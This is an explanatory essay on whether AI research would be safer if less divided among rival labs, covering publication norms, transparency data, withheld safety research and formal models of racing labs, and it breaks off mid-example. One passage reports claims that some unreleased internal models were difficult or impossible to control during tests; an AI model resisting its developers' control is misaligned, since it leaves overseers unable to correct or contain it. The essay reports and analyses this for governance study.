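# Would AI advance more safely if its research were less divided among rival labs?

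## The claim that AI research is too divided

A handful of companies make most of the world's strongest AI models. A *frontier lab* is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These labs compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and keep much of what they learn to themselves. Some researchers think this *fragmentation*, the division of research among organisations that do not share their findings, makes AI progress slower and more dangerous than it has to be. Others reply that working together has its own drawbacks, or that the number of labs racing matters more than what they share with each other.

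### From routine publication to private research

The secrecy is fairly recent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, recalls in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that by 2012 AI researchers routinely posted their papers online months before peer review. Companies behaved much as universities did. In 2017 a Google team published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The paper had about seven hundred citations before the team presented it at a conference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work and sometimes releasing the code with it. That year Shahar Avin, a Cambridge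 researcher, told Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, that open publication by industry labs seemed to be "growing into a norm".

This openness didn't last. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Google DeepMind also had commercial reasons to restrict publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had tightened its vetting of papers, a change also covered in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Fortune (2026), some strategically sensitive papers now had to wait six months so that competitors would not benefit. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one DeepMind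 researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

Meta stayed open for longer. LeCun once told CBS News that he had "no interest in" working for a company that did not practise open research, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* lists talk of restricting publications among his reasons for leaving Meta. The same article credits Chinese labs with the most advanced open models. These are *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and methods. *Openness*, the release of findings, code, data or model weights to outsiders, is therefore a matter of degree, since a lab can release one of these and withhold the rest.

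### What the proponents argue

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few private companies now decide who can work at the frontier and which research paths they may follow. He points out that a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, so the universities that produced many of the founding ideas can barely study the results. "Safety is not secrecy," he writes. "Safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and willing companies. He concedes that it would not match the big labs' budgets, but says scarcity might push it towards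 designs and safety methods that the labs overlook.

Konwinski's main precedent is the internet, where a few people kept the basic protocols open and whole industries were built on them. This supports the argument about innovation reasonably well, but it is less relevant to safety, because the designers of network protocols did not have to consider whether publishing one would help somebody build a weapon.

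LeCun argues that AI that matches human intelligence is still an unsolved scientific problem, and that solving it needs the whole research community because "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas". He also says publication protects researchers from fooling themselves, because he has watched ideas rise through company hierarchies looking amazing when nobody outside could check them. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that he went further in a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, saying that a worldwide collaborative effort could surpass the proprietary systems.

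LeCun's argument depends heavily on AI being "unsolved". He says that publication matters most for basic research and less as work approaches a product, where progress depends on know-how and infrastructure. If more capable AI now requires mostly engineering and computing power, exchange matters less by his own reasoning. He also says that a problem someone can solve in secret was probably not that difficult. No closed lab could refute this, because any problem it solved could be called easy afterward. He also has a stake in the debate as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up pursuing a different approach from the big labs' language models. David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, also thinks the science is young. He argues in Fortune (2026) that closing the field is most harmful while its deepest breakthroughs are still ahead.

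### Four claims in one

The case for a less divided field contains at least four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

1. **Exchange speeds discovery.** A group that can read a rival's result starts from there. Bostrom thought this plausible when a single lab chooses to open up, especially about theory, and could not settle it for a rule that pushes every lab towards openness.
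2. **Sharing cuts duplication.** *Duplication* is effort spent finding what another group already knows. It differs from *replication*, which checks a known result, and which LeCun wants more of. Sharing should reduce the first and make the second easier.
3. **More eyes catch more dangers.** Outsiders who can study a system can make it more capable as well as safer, so at first glance the effect on safety looks like a tie. Bostrom's tie-breaker is that developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether their system works and much less about whether it is safe, which leaves more room for wishful thinking about safety. Access is a live dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.
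4. **Cooperation reduces racing.** *Racing* means going faster or taking less care than one would without a rival, in order to arrive first. Miles Brundage, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that rapid development is already driving labs to cut corners. Developers who expect a share of the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed first. OpenAI's charter contained a promise of this kind: if a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting.

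The last claim concerns *collaboration*, meaning joint work or agreed exchange between organisations, which need not be public. The distinction matters because publishing can make a race worse. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, so more of them end up close to the front. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished, a leader who is two months ahead would lose the lead by waiting for it, while one who is two years ahead would not. With enough competitors near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) reaches a related result in a formal model, where extra teams, enmity between teams and more information can each increase the danger. Someone could therefore accept that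 exchange speeds discovery and oppose it for that reason.

### The objections

*Coordination cost* is the time, money and quality lost in getting separate people or organisations to work together. Joint projects need meetings, common standards and somebody to settle disputes. Bostrom mentions a different risk for loose open projects, which is that they improve by small local steps and never search patiently for the best overall design. Patrick Lin, a professor, told Conn that cooperation would speed research and help avoid a race, but he doubted that there was one AI community to coordinate, calling it a "Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities". The coordination cost depends heavily on the remedy, ranging from almost nothing for reading a competitor's paper to a great deal for building a model with that competitor.

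A harder problem is that a company that cannot keep an idea to itself may not pay for the research that produces it. Bostrom traces this argument to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Monopoly profits make existing ideas more expensive to use, but they also fund new ones. The transformer is the standard cautionary example. Google patented aspects of it, but nobody pays Google to use it, the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla remarks in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). That Chinese news report covers a study in which more than half of AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars had never led a scientific paper.

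Some incentives would remain if research were open. Copying takes time, so the originator keeps a head start, and a firm can profit from what it sells alongside the idea. Researchers also like to publish, and LeCun says that secretive companies struggle to hire good ones. Recent evidence for his claim is mixed. DeepMind lost staff around the time it tightened its publication rules, but 25% of those who left over twelve months went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the firm Zeki reported by Fortune. Konwinski criticizes both of those labs for being closed, so a wish to publish probably does not explain most of the moves.

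Publishing research can also spread dangerous knowledge. A published method reaches everyone, including people planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and nobody can take it back. Konwinski grants this, and his essay rejects "openness at all costs". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which favours cooperation, also accepts that developers should withhold some information for reasons of safety, security, ethics or law. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that many harms stem less from openness than from how available and capable a model is, and that people can misuse proprietary models at scale too. That is true, but a company can cut off a customer who misuses its model unless the customer has a copy of the weights.

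The remaining objection is to *pooling*, which means putting staff, money or computing power into one shared project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence. A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still race each other and China might speed up in response. It would probably bring more bureaucracy and could reduce innovation. It would also leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, and make it easier for a small group to seize power. A single project could be more or less secure than several, since it would have fewer systems to defend but be a more valuable target for thieves. Forethought's best guess, which it holds with great uncertainty, is that centralising is "probably net bad". Konwinski would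 presumably agree, since he also objects to concentrated power and thinks a handful of closed labs is already too concentrated.

### The number of rivals and the exchange between them

So one side calls the field too divided and the other fears that it will become too united, and they can both be worried about the same few companies. The word "fragmentation" causes much of this confusion, because it runs together how many groups do the research and how much they tell each other. These can vary separately:

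| | Little exchange of findings | Free exchange of findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Many independent groups** | Today's frontier labs | Academic AI, 1990s–2010s |
| **One shared project** | The Manhattan Project | CERN |

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, put the work under one authority and practised *compartmentalisation*, which meant that members learned only what their own task required. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, pools money from many states and publishes its results. These examples fit the table only roughly, since CERN hosts experiments that compete with each other and today's AI labs still publish some of their work, but the table shows that "less divided" could mean several quite different changes.

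Konwinski's commons would increase exchange and add one more serious competitor. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, also wants more rivals, and shared research on basic problems that no company can sell directly. He admits that more labs at the frontier may make loss of control or theft of model weights more likely. Forethought asks about merging the groups, regardless of what they publish afterward. A government that merged the labs for national security might well create a single project that exchanged less with the outside world than the labs do now, closer to the Manhattan Project than to CERN.

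### Safety findings and capability findings

The answer also depends on what the labs would share. *Capability research* makes AI systems able to do more, and *safety research* makes them less likely to cause harm. Bostrom judged that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else, but he found openness about science and source code much harder to judge. Similarly, OpenAI said in its charter that it expected to publish less overall but share more safety, policy and standards research. An essay from the Future of Life Institute also distinguishes technical information, such as papers and code, from strategic information, such as a lab's goals and forecasts. A government can prepare better if it knows what a lab expects to build next year, even without seeing the source code.

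Safety findings can't always be separated from capability findings, though. Frazier's list of problems for shared research includes methods for keeping AI aligned with human intentions, but also efficient training strategies, which are plainly capability research. A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards helps both the people repairing them and the people who want to defeat them. Bostrom adds that safety researchers are likely to publish anyway, so a general increase in openness would speed up capability research more, and safety work could fall behind even as both got faster. Sharing everything might therefore increase the danger, while sharing only safety findings might reduce it.

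### How to test the claim

No single kind of evidence can settle all this. The best evidence on how exchange affects the speed of discovery comes from *natural experiments*, events outside researchers' control that change conditions for some groups and not others. Most of the useful ones happened in other sciences, so applying them to AI requires further argument. The same method can show whether investment falls when firms lose exclusive rights. Laboratory experiments can vary communication between groups while holding everything else fixed, but they use toy problems. Duplication is hard to measure because the relevant work is secret, so counts depend on what labs disclose or on records that become available years later. Industries where competitors report accidents and flaws to each other can provide evidence on whether more dangers are found when more people look for them. A race towards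 advanced AI will happen at most once, so the evidence on racing has to come from formal models, whose results depend on their assumptions, and from historical cases such as nuclear research, which also bears on the spread of dangerous knowledge. Studies of large teams and past AI collaborations can estimate the resources that coordination takes. Surveys of researchers and statements by lab leaders are evidence about which arrangements people would accept, but much weaker evidence about which ones would work.

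## How closed and divided AI research is now

Nobody outside the frontier labs can count the research those labs keep private, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Disclosure scores and paper counts give some idea of how much research groups tell each other, and counts of models and developers show how many groups there are.

### What companies disclose

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT has published since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 of the 23 companies the team contacted on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and code, 30 cover the model itself, including its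 design, abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team gathered public information itself.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
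| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies changed. In 2024 the team asked companies for reports for the first time, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised that year's scores. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored in the bottom half. The average could therefore have dropped even if no company had become more secretive.

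Still, some of the retreat is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remains one of the top scorers. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team. The declines also varied widely, from 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic, 6 for Google and 14 for OpenAI to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Mistral submitted no report in 2025, which may explain part of its drop, since companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

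Meta and Mistral, which fell furthest, are both known for open-weight models, but open weights don't reveal what data the developer used, how much computing power the training took, what risks the company tested for, or who uses the model. Developers of open-weight models score higher on average than the others, but Wan and colleagues show that they are split, with IBM and AI21 Labs at 81 and the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba at 30.

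The Index also measures scientific exchange only roughly, because a company can earn points for disclosing its water use or its largest government contracts, which wouldn't help a rival's researchers. The more relevant indicators cover whether outsiders could reproduce the training data or repeat the company's evaluations. Only IBM gives enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

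### Who makes the models and who writes the papers

Companies now make nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, attributes 87 of 2025's 95 notable models to industry, or 91.6%. Academia produced one, industry and academia together produced five, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 42 of the 95.

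These figures come from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation counts. The list doesn't cover every model, and it changes as Epoch adds more. The chapter gives 50 notable models for the United States in 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59. Industry's share is over 90% in both versions.

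Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and only four with fully open-source training code. In 2020 the two kinds of release were about equally common. The AI Index also charts the twenty organisations with the most notable models in 2025, and none of the Transparency Index's three top scorers is among them. This suggests that the most transparent companies are mostly not the ones whose methods frontier researchers would most like to read about.

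AI research looks more open when measured by the number of papers published. In OpenAlex, a public bibliographic database, the number of AI publications grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, and companies produced 11.5% of the 2024 papers whose authors' affiliations are known. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* uses the same database and ranks Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft highest among companies over the five years to 2025. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) found that Google and Microsoft also led in total publications over the previous thirteen years, though OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind received more citations per paper.

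Younger companies contribute less to this literature, and more than half of the billion-dollar start-ups in the study that 许 reported had never led a paper. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model may have little research to publish, so the figure is more informative about companies like OpenAI, but it doesn't separate them from the rest.

Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers published in 2022 but only six of those published in 2024, though the 2024 list may still change as citations accumulate. Google researchers contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. Companies may be publishing fewer major results, or they may be publishing more of them with outside co-authors, which would hardly be a sign of a closed field.

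A count of papers can miss growing secrecy, because a lab can publish as many as ever while holding back the ones that matter. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* described labs holding back research in early 2024. Technology companies had spent a decade luring academics by promising they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research.

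### More developers near the front

The number of competitors grew while companies were disclosing less. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts the developers on the "AI Economic Frontier", meaning those with a text model whose quality no competitor offers at a lower price. It compares the models on sale each month, using a weighted index of common benchmarks to measure quality. Two developers were on the frontier three years ago, and eight are now. The total number of language model developers also grew, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

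The eight companies are not all frontier labs. A company with a very cheap, middling model can qualify, because the price-performance frontier runs from cheap, weak models to expensive, strong ones. The count is therefore evidence that more companies can sell a competitive model, but not that all eight are close to building the strongest system in the world.

Even so, the OECD finds that a model typically stays on this frontier for only a few months. If leads in capability are about as short, they fall in the range that worried Bostrom, where a leader that pauses for safety work loses its lead. The brief also describes far more concentration further up the supply chain, where Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI processors in 2023 and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The rival developers depend on many of the same suppliers, which could make them easier to coordinate or regulate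 than their number suggests.

By these measurements, AI is in the "many groups, little exchange" corner of the earlier table and is moving further into it. The evidence that the number of groups is growing is firmer than the evidence that exchange is declining, because prices and model releases are public, while the disclosure scores depend on a changing questionnaire.

### Safety research that stays inside the labs

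Labs have an obvious commercial motive to keep capability research secret. Secrecy about safety research would be more troubling, since even people who are wary of openness mostly want safety findings to spread. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 published papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about one in eight, were about safety and reliability. They compared five leading companies with six American universities and found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on the stages before a model's release. That leaves outsiders to study what models do once people use them, and the Transparency Index finds that companies also disclose least about this.

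The only evidence about the unpublished part is testimony. The fullest collection is *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. It quotes Calvin French-Owen, who wrote after leaving OpenAI in 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that most of the work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, partly disagreed, saying that the company does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, while Gao was talking about a smaller body of work on catastrophic risks from AI itself.

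People also disagree about how much pressure there is. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to extreme risks. Gao had not felt such pressure but warned that his experience might be unusual. A former policy researcher at the company said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A former technical employee recalled that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

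Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the lab had become cautious about publishing papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. Two senior Anthropic researchers gave the essay's author a milder account of their own lab. One said in 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

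Labs may leave safety work unpublished more because of the effort of writing it up than because they want to keep it from rivals. Researchers under pressure to ship the next model have little time to write papers, and a lot of safety work consists of engineering improvements that nobody would call discoveries. According to the essay, reasons like these probably account for most of what stays unpublished. Some findings, such as ways to bypass a released model's safeguards, may also be too dangerous to publish.

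Labs may also have self-interested reasons to withhold safety research. A technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so a company may want to keep it from competitors, much as self-driving car companies keep crash data to themselves. A lab that expects tighter regulation might gain by being the first able to comply. Announcing an unsolved danger also makes a company look bad, as does announcing a fix that it considers too expensive to use. The essay presents these mostly as plausible incentives and cites no internal memo or leaked decision showing that a lab withheld an important safety finding for profit.

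This evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of people the author happened to be able to reach, several of them anonymous and some describing a company they had already left. Nobody specifies what "most" counts, so it could mean most projects, most hours of work or most of the useful ideas. The evidence does establish that OpenAI and Anthropic keep some safety research internal, because people from both say so. How much useful knowledge this withholds from other labs is unknown.

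### The models that nobody outside has seen

The labs also keep whole models to themselves. In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources to describe internal debates at the two companies. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the Axios story, the sources described internal systems far more capable than anything either company had released. Some of these systems were difficult or even impossible to control during internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models.

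Two dozen sources is a lot for this kind of story, but they are anonymous, and "far more capable" is not a measurement. Alarmed employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

If the sources are right, the public measurements understate how closed the field is. The Transparency Index scores a company's flagship model, and the OECD compares models that customers can buy. Neither covers a system that only its developer's employees can use. These missing models would be the most important ones for outside safety researchers to examine, and keeping future models internal would widen the gap. But this case is awkward for advocates of openness, because the staff's reason for holding the models back is that they may be too dangerous to release. Letting a few trusted outsiders test such a model would be very different from publishing it.

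### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

Duplication is hard to observe between AI labs, but a dispute in mathematics offers a glimpse. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can: under a smooth outside force, the equations can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

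The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but they had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the work. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, also produced with heavy help from AI. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes the proof, which needs no outside force and so goes further than OpenAI's result. Enikos' *«Πόλεμος» μαθηματικών και φόβοι ότι η επιστημονική έρευνα χάνει την αξιοπιστία της* (2026), a Greek news report, connects the clash to wider fears about the credibility of research.

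The case shows that groups with ties to rival labs can work on the same problem at nearly the same time and end up fighting over credit. The two sides' accounts differ on whether work was duplicated. If OpenAI is right that its agents reached the result independently, some of their work probably repeated what Buckmaster and Alpöge already knew. Buckmaster says the idea had already travelled between the groups, which would make the problem a race to publish rather than a lack of exchange. The second proof was also more than a copy of the first, so it would be wrong to dismiss either group's effort as waste.

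One quarrel also can't show how common duplication is. People heard about this one because the problem was famous and somebody complained, but nobody complains when two labs separately discover the same training trick and never publish it. Mathematicians expect to publish their proofs eventually, whereas a lab may keep a training method secret for as long as it is useful. And Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept unfinished work private, as academics did long before AI labs existed.

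It is also hard to judge how much is lost when labs duplicate a result. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a hundred years of work for a single agent. That is a lot of computing, but it took less than four days. When AI does the work, a lab may lose mainly computing power, and the human researchers mainly credit.

### Knowledge that moves without being published

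Buckmaster's complaint is about a leak, and none of the counts above measure leaks. A company can score 14 for transparency while its rivals know a lot about how it works.

People carry much of this knowledge when they change jobs. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. In June 2026 The Information reported that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. A contract can forbid researchers to take documents, but they will still remember which expensive experiments failed. That knowledge might save a new employer months of work, and it wouldn't show up in a count of publications.

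A developer can also copy some of a rival's progress from the rival's products, without reading any of its research, by training a model on the answers the rival's model gives. This technique is called distillation. The Transparency Index has indicators for whether companies disclose which other models theirs derive from and how they guard their weights against theft. These indicators cover only what companies choose to disclose, so they don't measure how much copying or theft has taken place.

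*On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", so labs in the same place may share research unofficially through conversation. This would reduce duplication among the leading American companies, many of whose researchers know each other. It would help much less for a university on another continent, or for an outside safety researcher who needs the details in writing to check them.

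## Formal models of rival labs and of sharing between them

Economists and philosophers build small mathematical models to study how labs would behave if there were fewer of them, or if they told each other more. Counts of labs and papers can't show this, and nobody can rerun the race under different conditions. The modelers write down what each lab wants and then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone. Such a model can show whether a claim like "sharing reduces racing" follows from its premises, and which premises it needs, but it doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

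### A race in which caution costs points

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong and colleagues first circulated in 2013. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

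A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If *μ* is large, the best team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, but if *μ* is small, a mediocre team can win by taking fewer precautions.

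In the simplest case no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. So it loses *ε*/*n*.

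The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is below *en*, and 0 otherwise.

The model has two other versions. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks because they have little chance otherwise. With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For example, at *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up could match the leader's score only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain.

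The first two rows below give the probability of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. The other two rows are calculated from the same formulas with different values.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, enmity halved | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Two teams, range of capability halved | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

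Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. At higher values of *μ*, however, extra teams can lower the risk under private information, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Less intuitively, the risk is higher when teams know more. Under private information, a reckless winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Under public information, the winner is reckless if the top two teams are close together. As *μ* grows, the probability of a close race falls in proportion to 1/*μ*, while the probability that every team is weak falls much faster, in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ. A team that knows nothing, even about itself, can't tell whether it is in a close race, so it has less reason to take risks.

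"Information" in this model means knowing how far along a team is, as a rival might learn from a benchmark score, not how the team got there. Sharing methods would change other parts of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries or merging projects could build trust and so reduce enmity (the third row). But sharing methods would also bring the teams' capabilities closer together (the fourth row), which raises the risk sharply. The model can therefore support either side of the argument about openness, depending on which effect is larger.

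### What luck changes

In this race the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model for two competing states. Each state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, and a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, controls how steeply. At *m* = 0 both states are equally likely to win, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches the original.

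Allowing for luck reverses part of the earlier result. When competitors learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and take fewer risks, while others find that they are close and cut corners. In a very decisive race, the corner-cutting outweighs the added caution, so public information is riskier than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues had found. In a less decisive race, the caution outweighs the corner-cutting, and public information is safer. In one worked case with high enmity, the switch comes at about *m* = 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, but real labs know something about their own abilities.

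Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The country rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. An honest count of Soviet missiles might have prevented some of this buildup.

For AI, the result implies that the value of openness about progress depends on how mature the field is. If LeCun is right that the main ideas are still missing, a small lead in today's methods does little to decide who wins, and labs would be safer knowing where their rivals stand. If the remaining work is mostly engineering and computing power, a small lead could be decisive, and the same knowledge could make labs rush.

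In the original model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a second change, which makes the model more like the present, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's technology contribute to the danger too, as it would if several labs were running powerful systems at once. Each competitor then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious.

### The same resources split among more firms

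*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms divide the same total resources, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

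A single firm holding all the resources has no rival to overtake, so speed only brings its reward sooner. When two firms hold half each, speed also raises a firm's chance of winning at the other's expense. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this shift in odds, but both firms spend money on it that could have gone to safety.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the danger is so great that reaching AGI goes from an expected gain for a firm to an expected loss. The firms keep racing anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where she teaches, that because other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and finds a similar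 "suicide region", where firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. An agreement to share the prize weakens the motive to deploy first.

The critical size matters for policy because extra resources can make AGI safer when the market has fewer firms than that, but make it more dangerous when the market has more. In the smaller market, each firm has enough to pursue both speed and safety. Extra resources bring AGI sooner in either case. So Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This is nearly the opposite of Konwinski's plan for a publicly funded newcomer. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public project can help if it puts safety ahead of speed, because private rivals then behave more cautiously. Whether a research commons would make the race safer might therefore depend on whether its managers cared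 about coming first.

### When two firms would slow down by themselves

All the models so far cover a single decision, but real labs watch each other for years and can react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without any government forcing them, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged labs to do in September 2026.

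At each moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and a wider gap between the firm and the threshold never makes it less likely. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

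Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go flat out, with pacing, in which firms that are level at the threshold advance together with it. They summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing exactly as attractive as it really is. Take *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, as in one of their examples:

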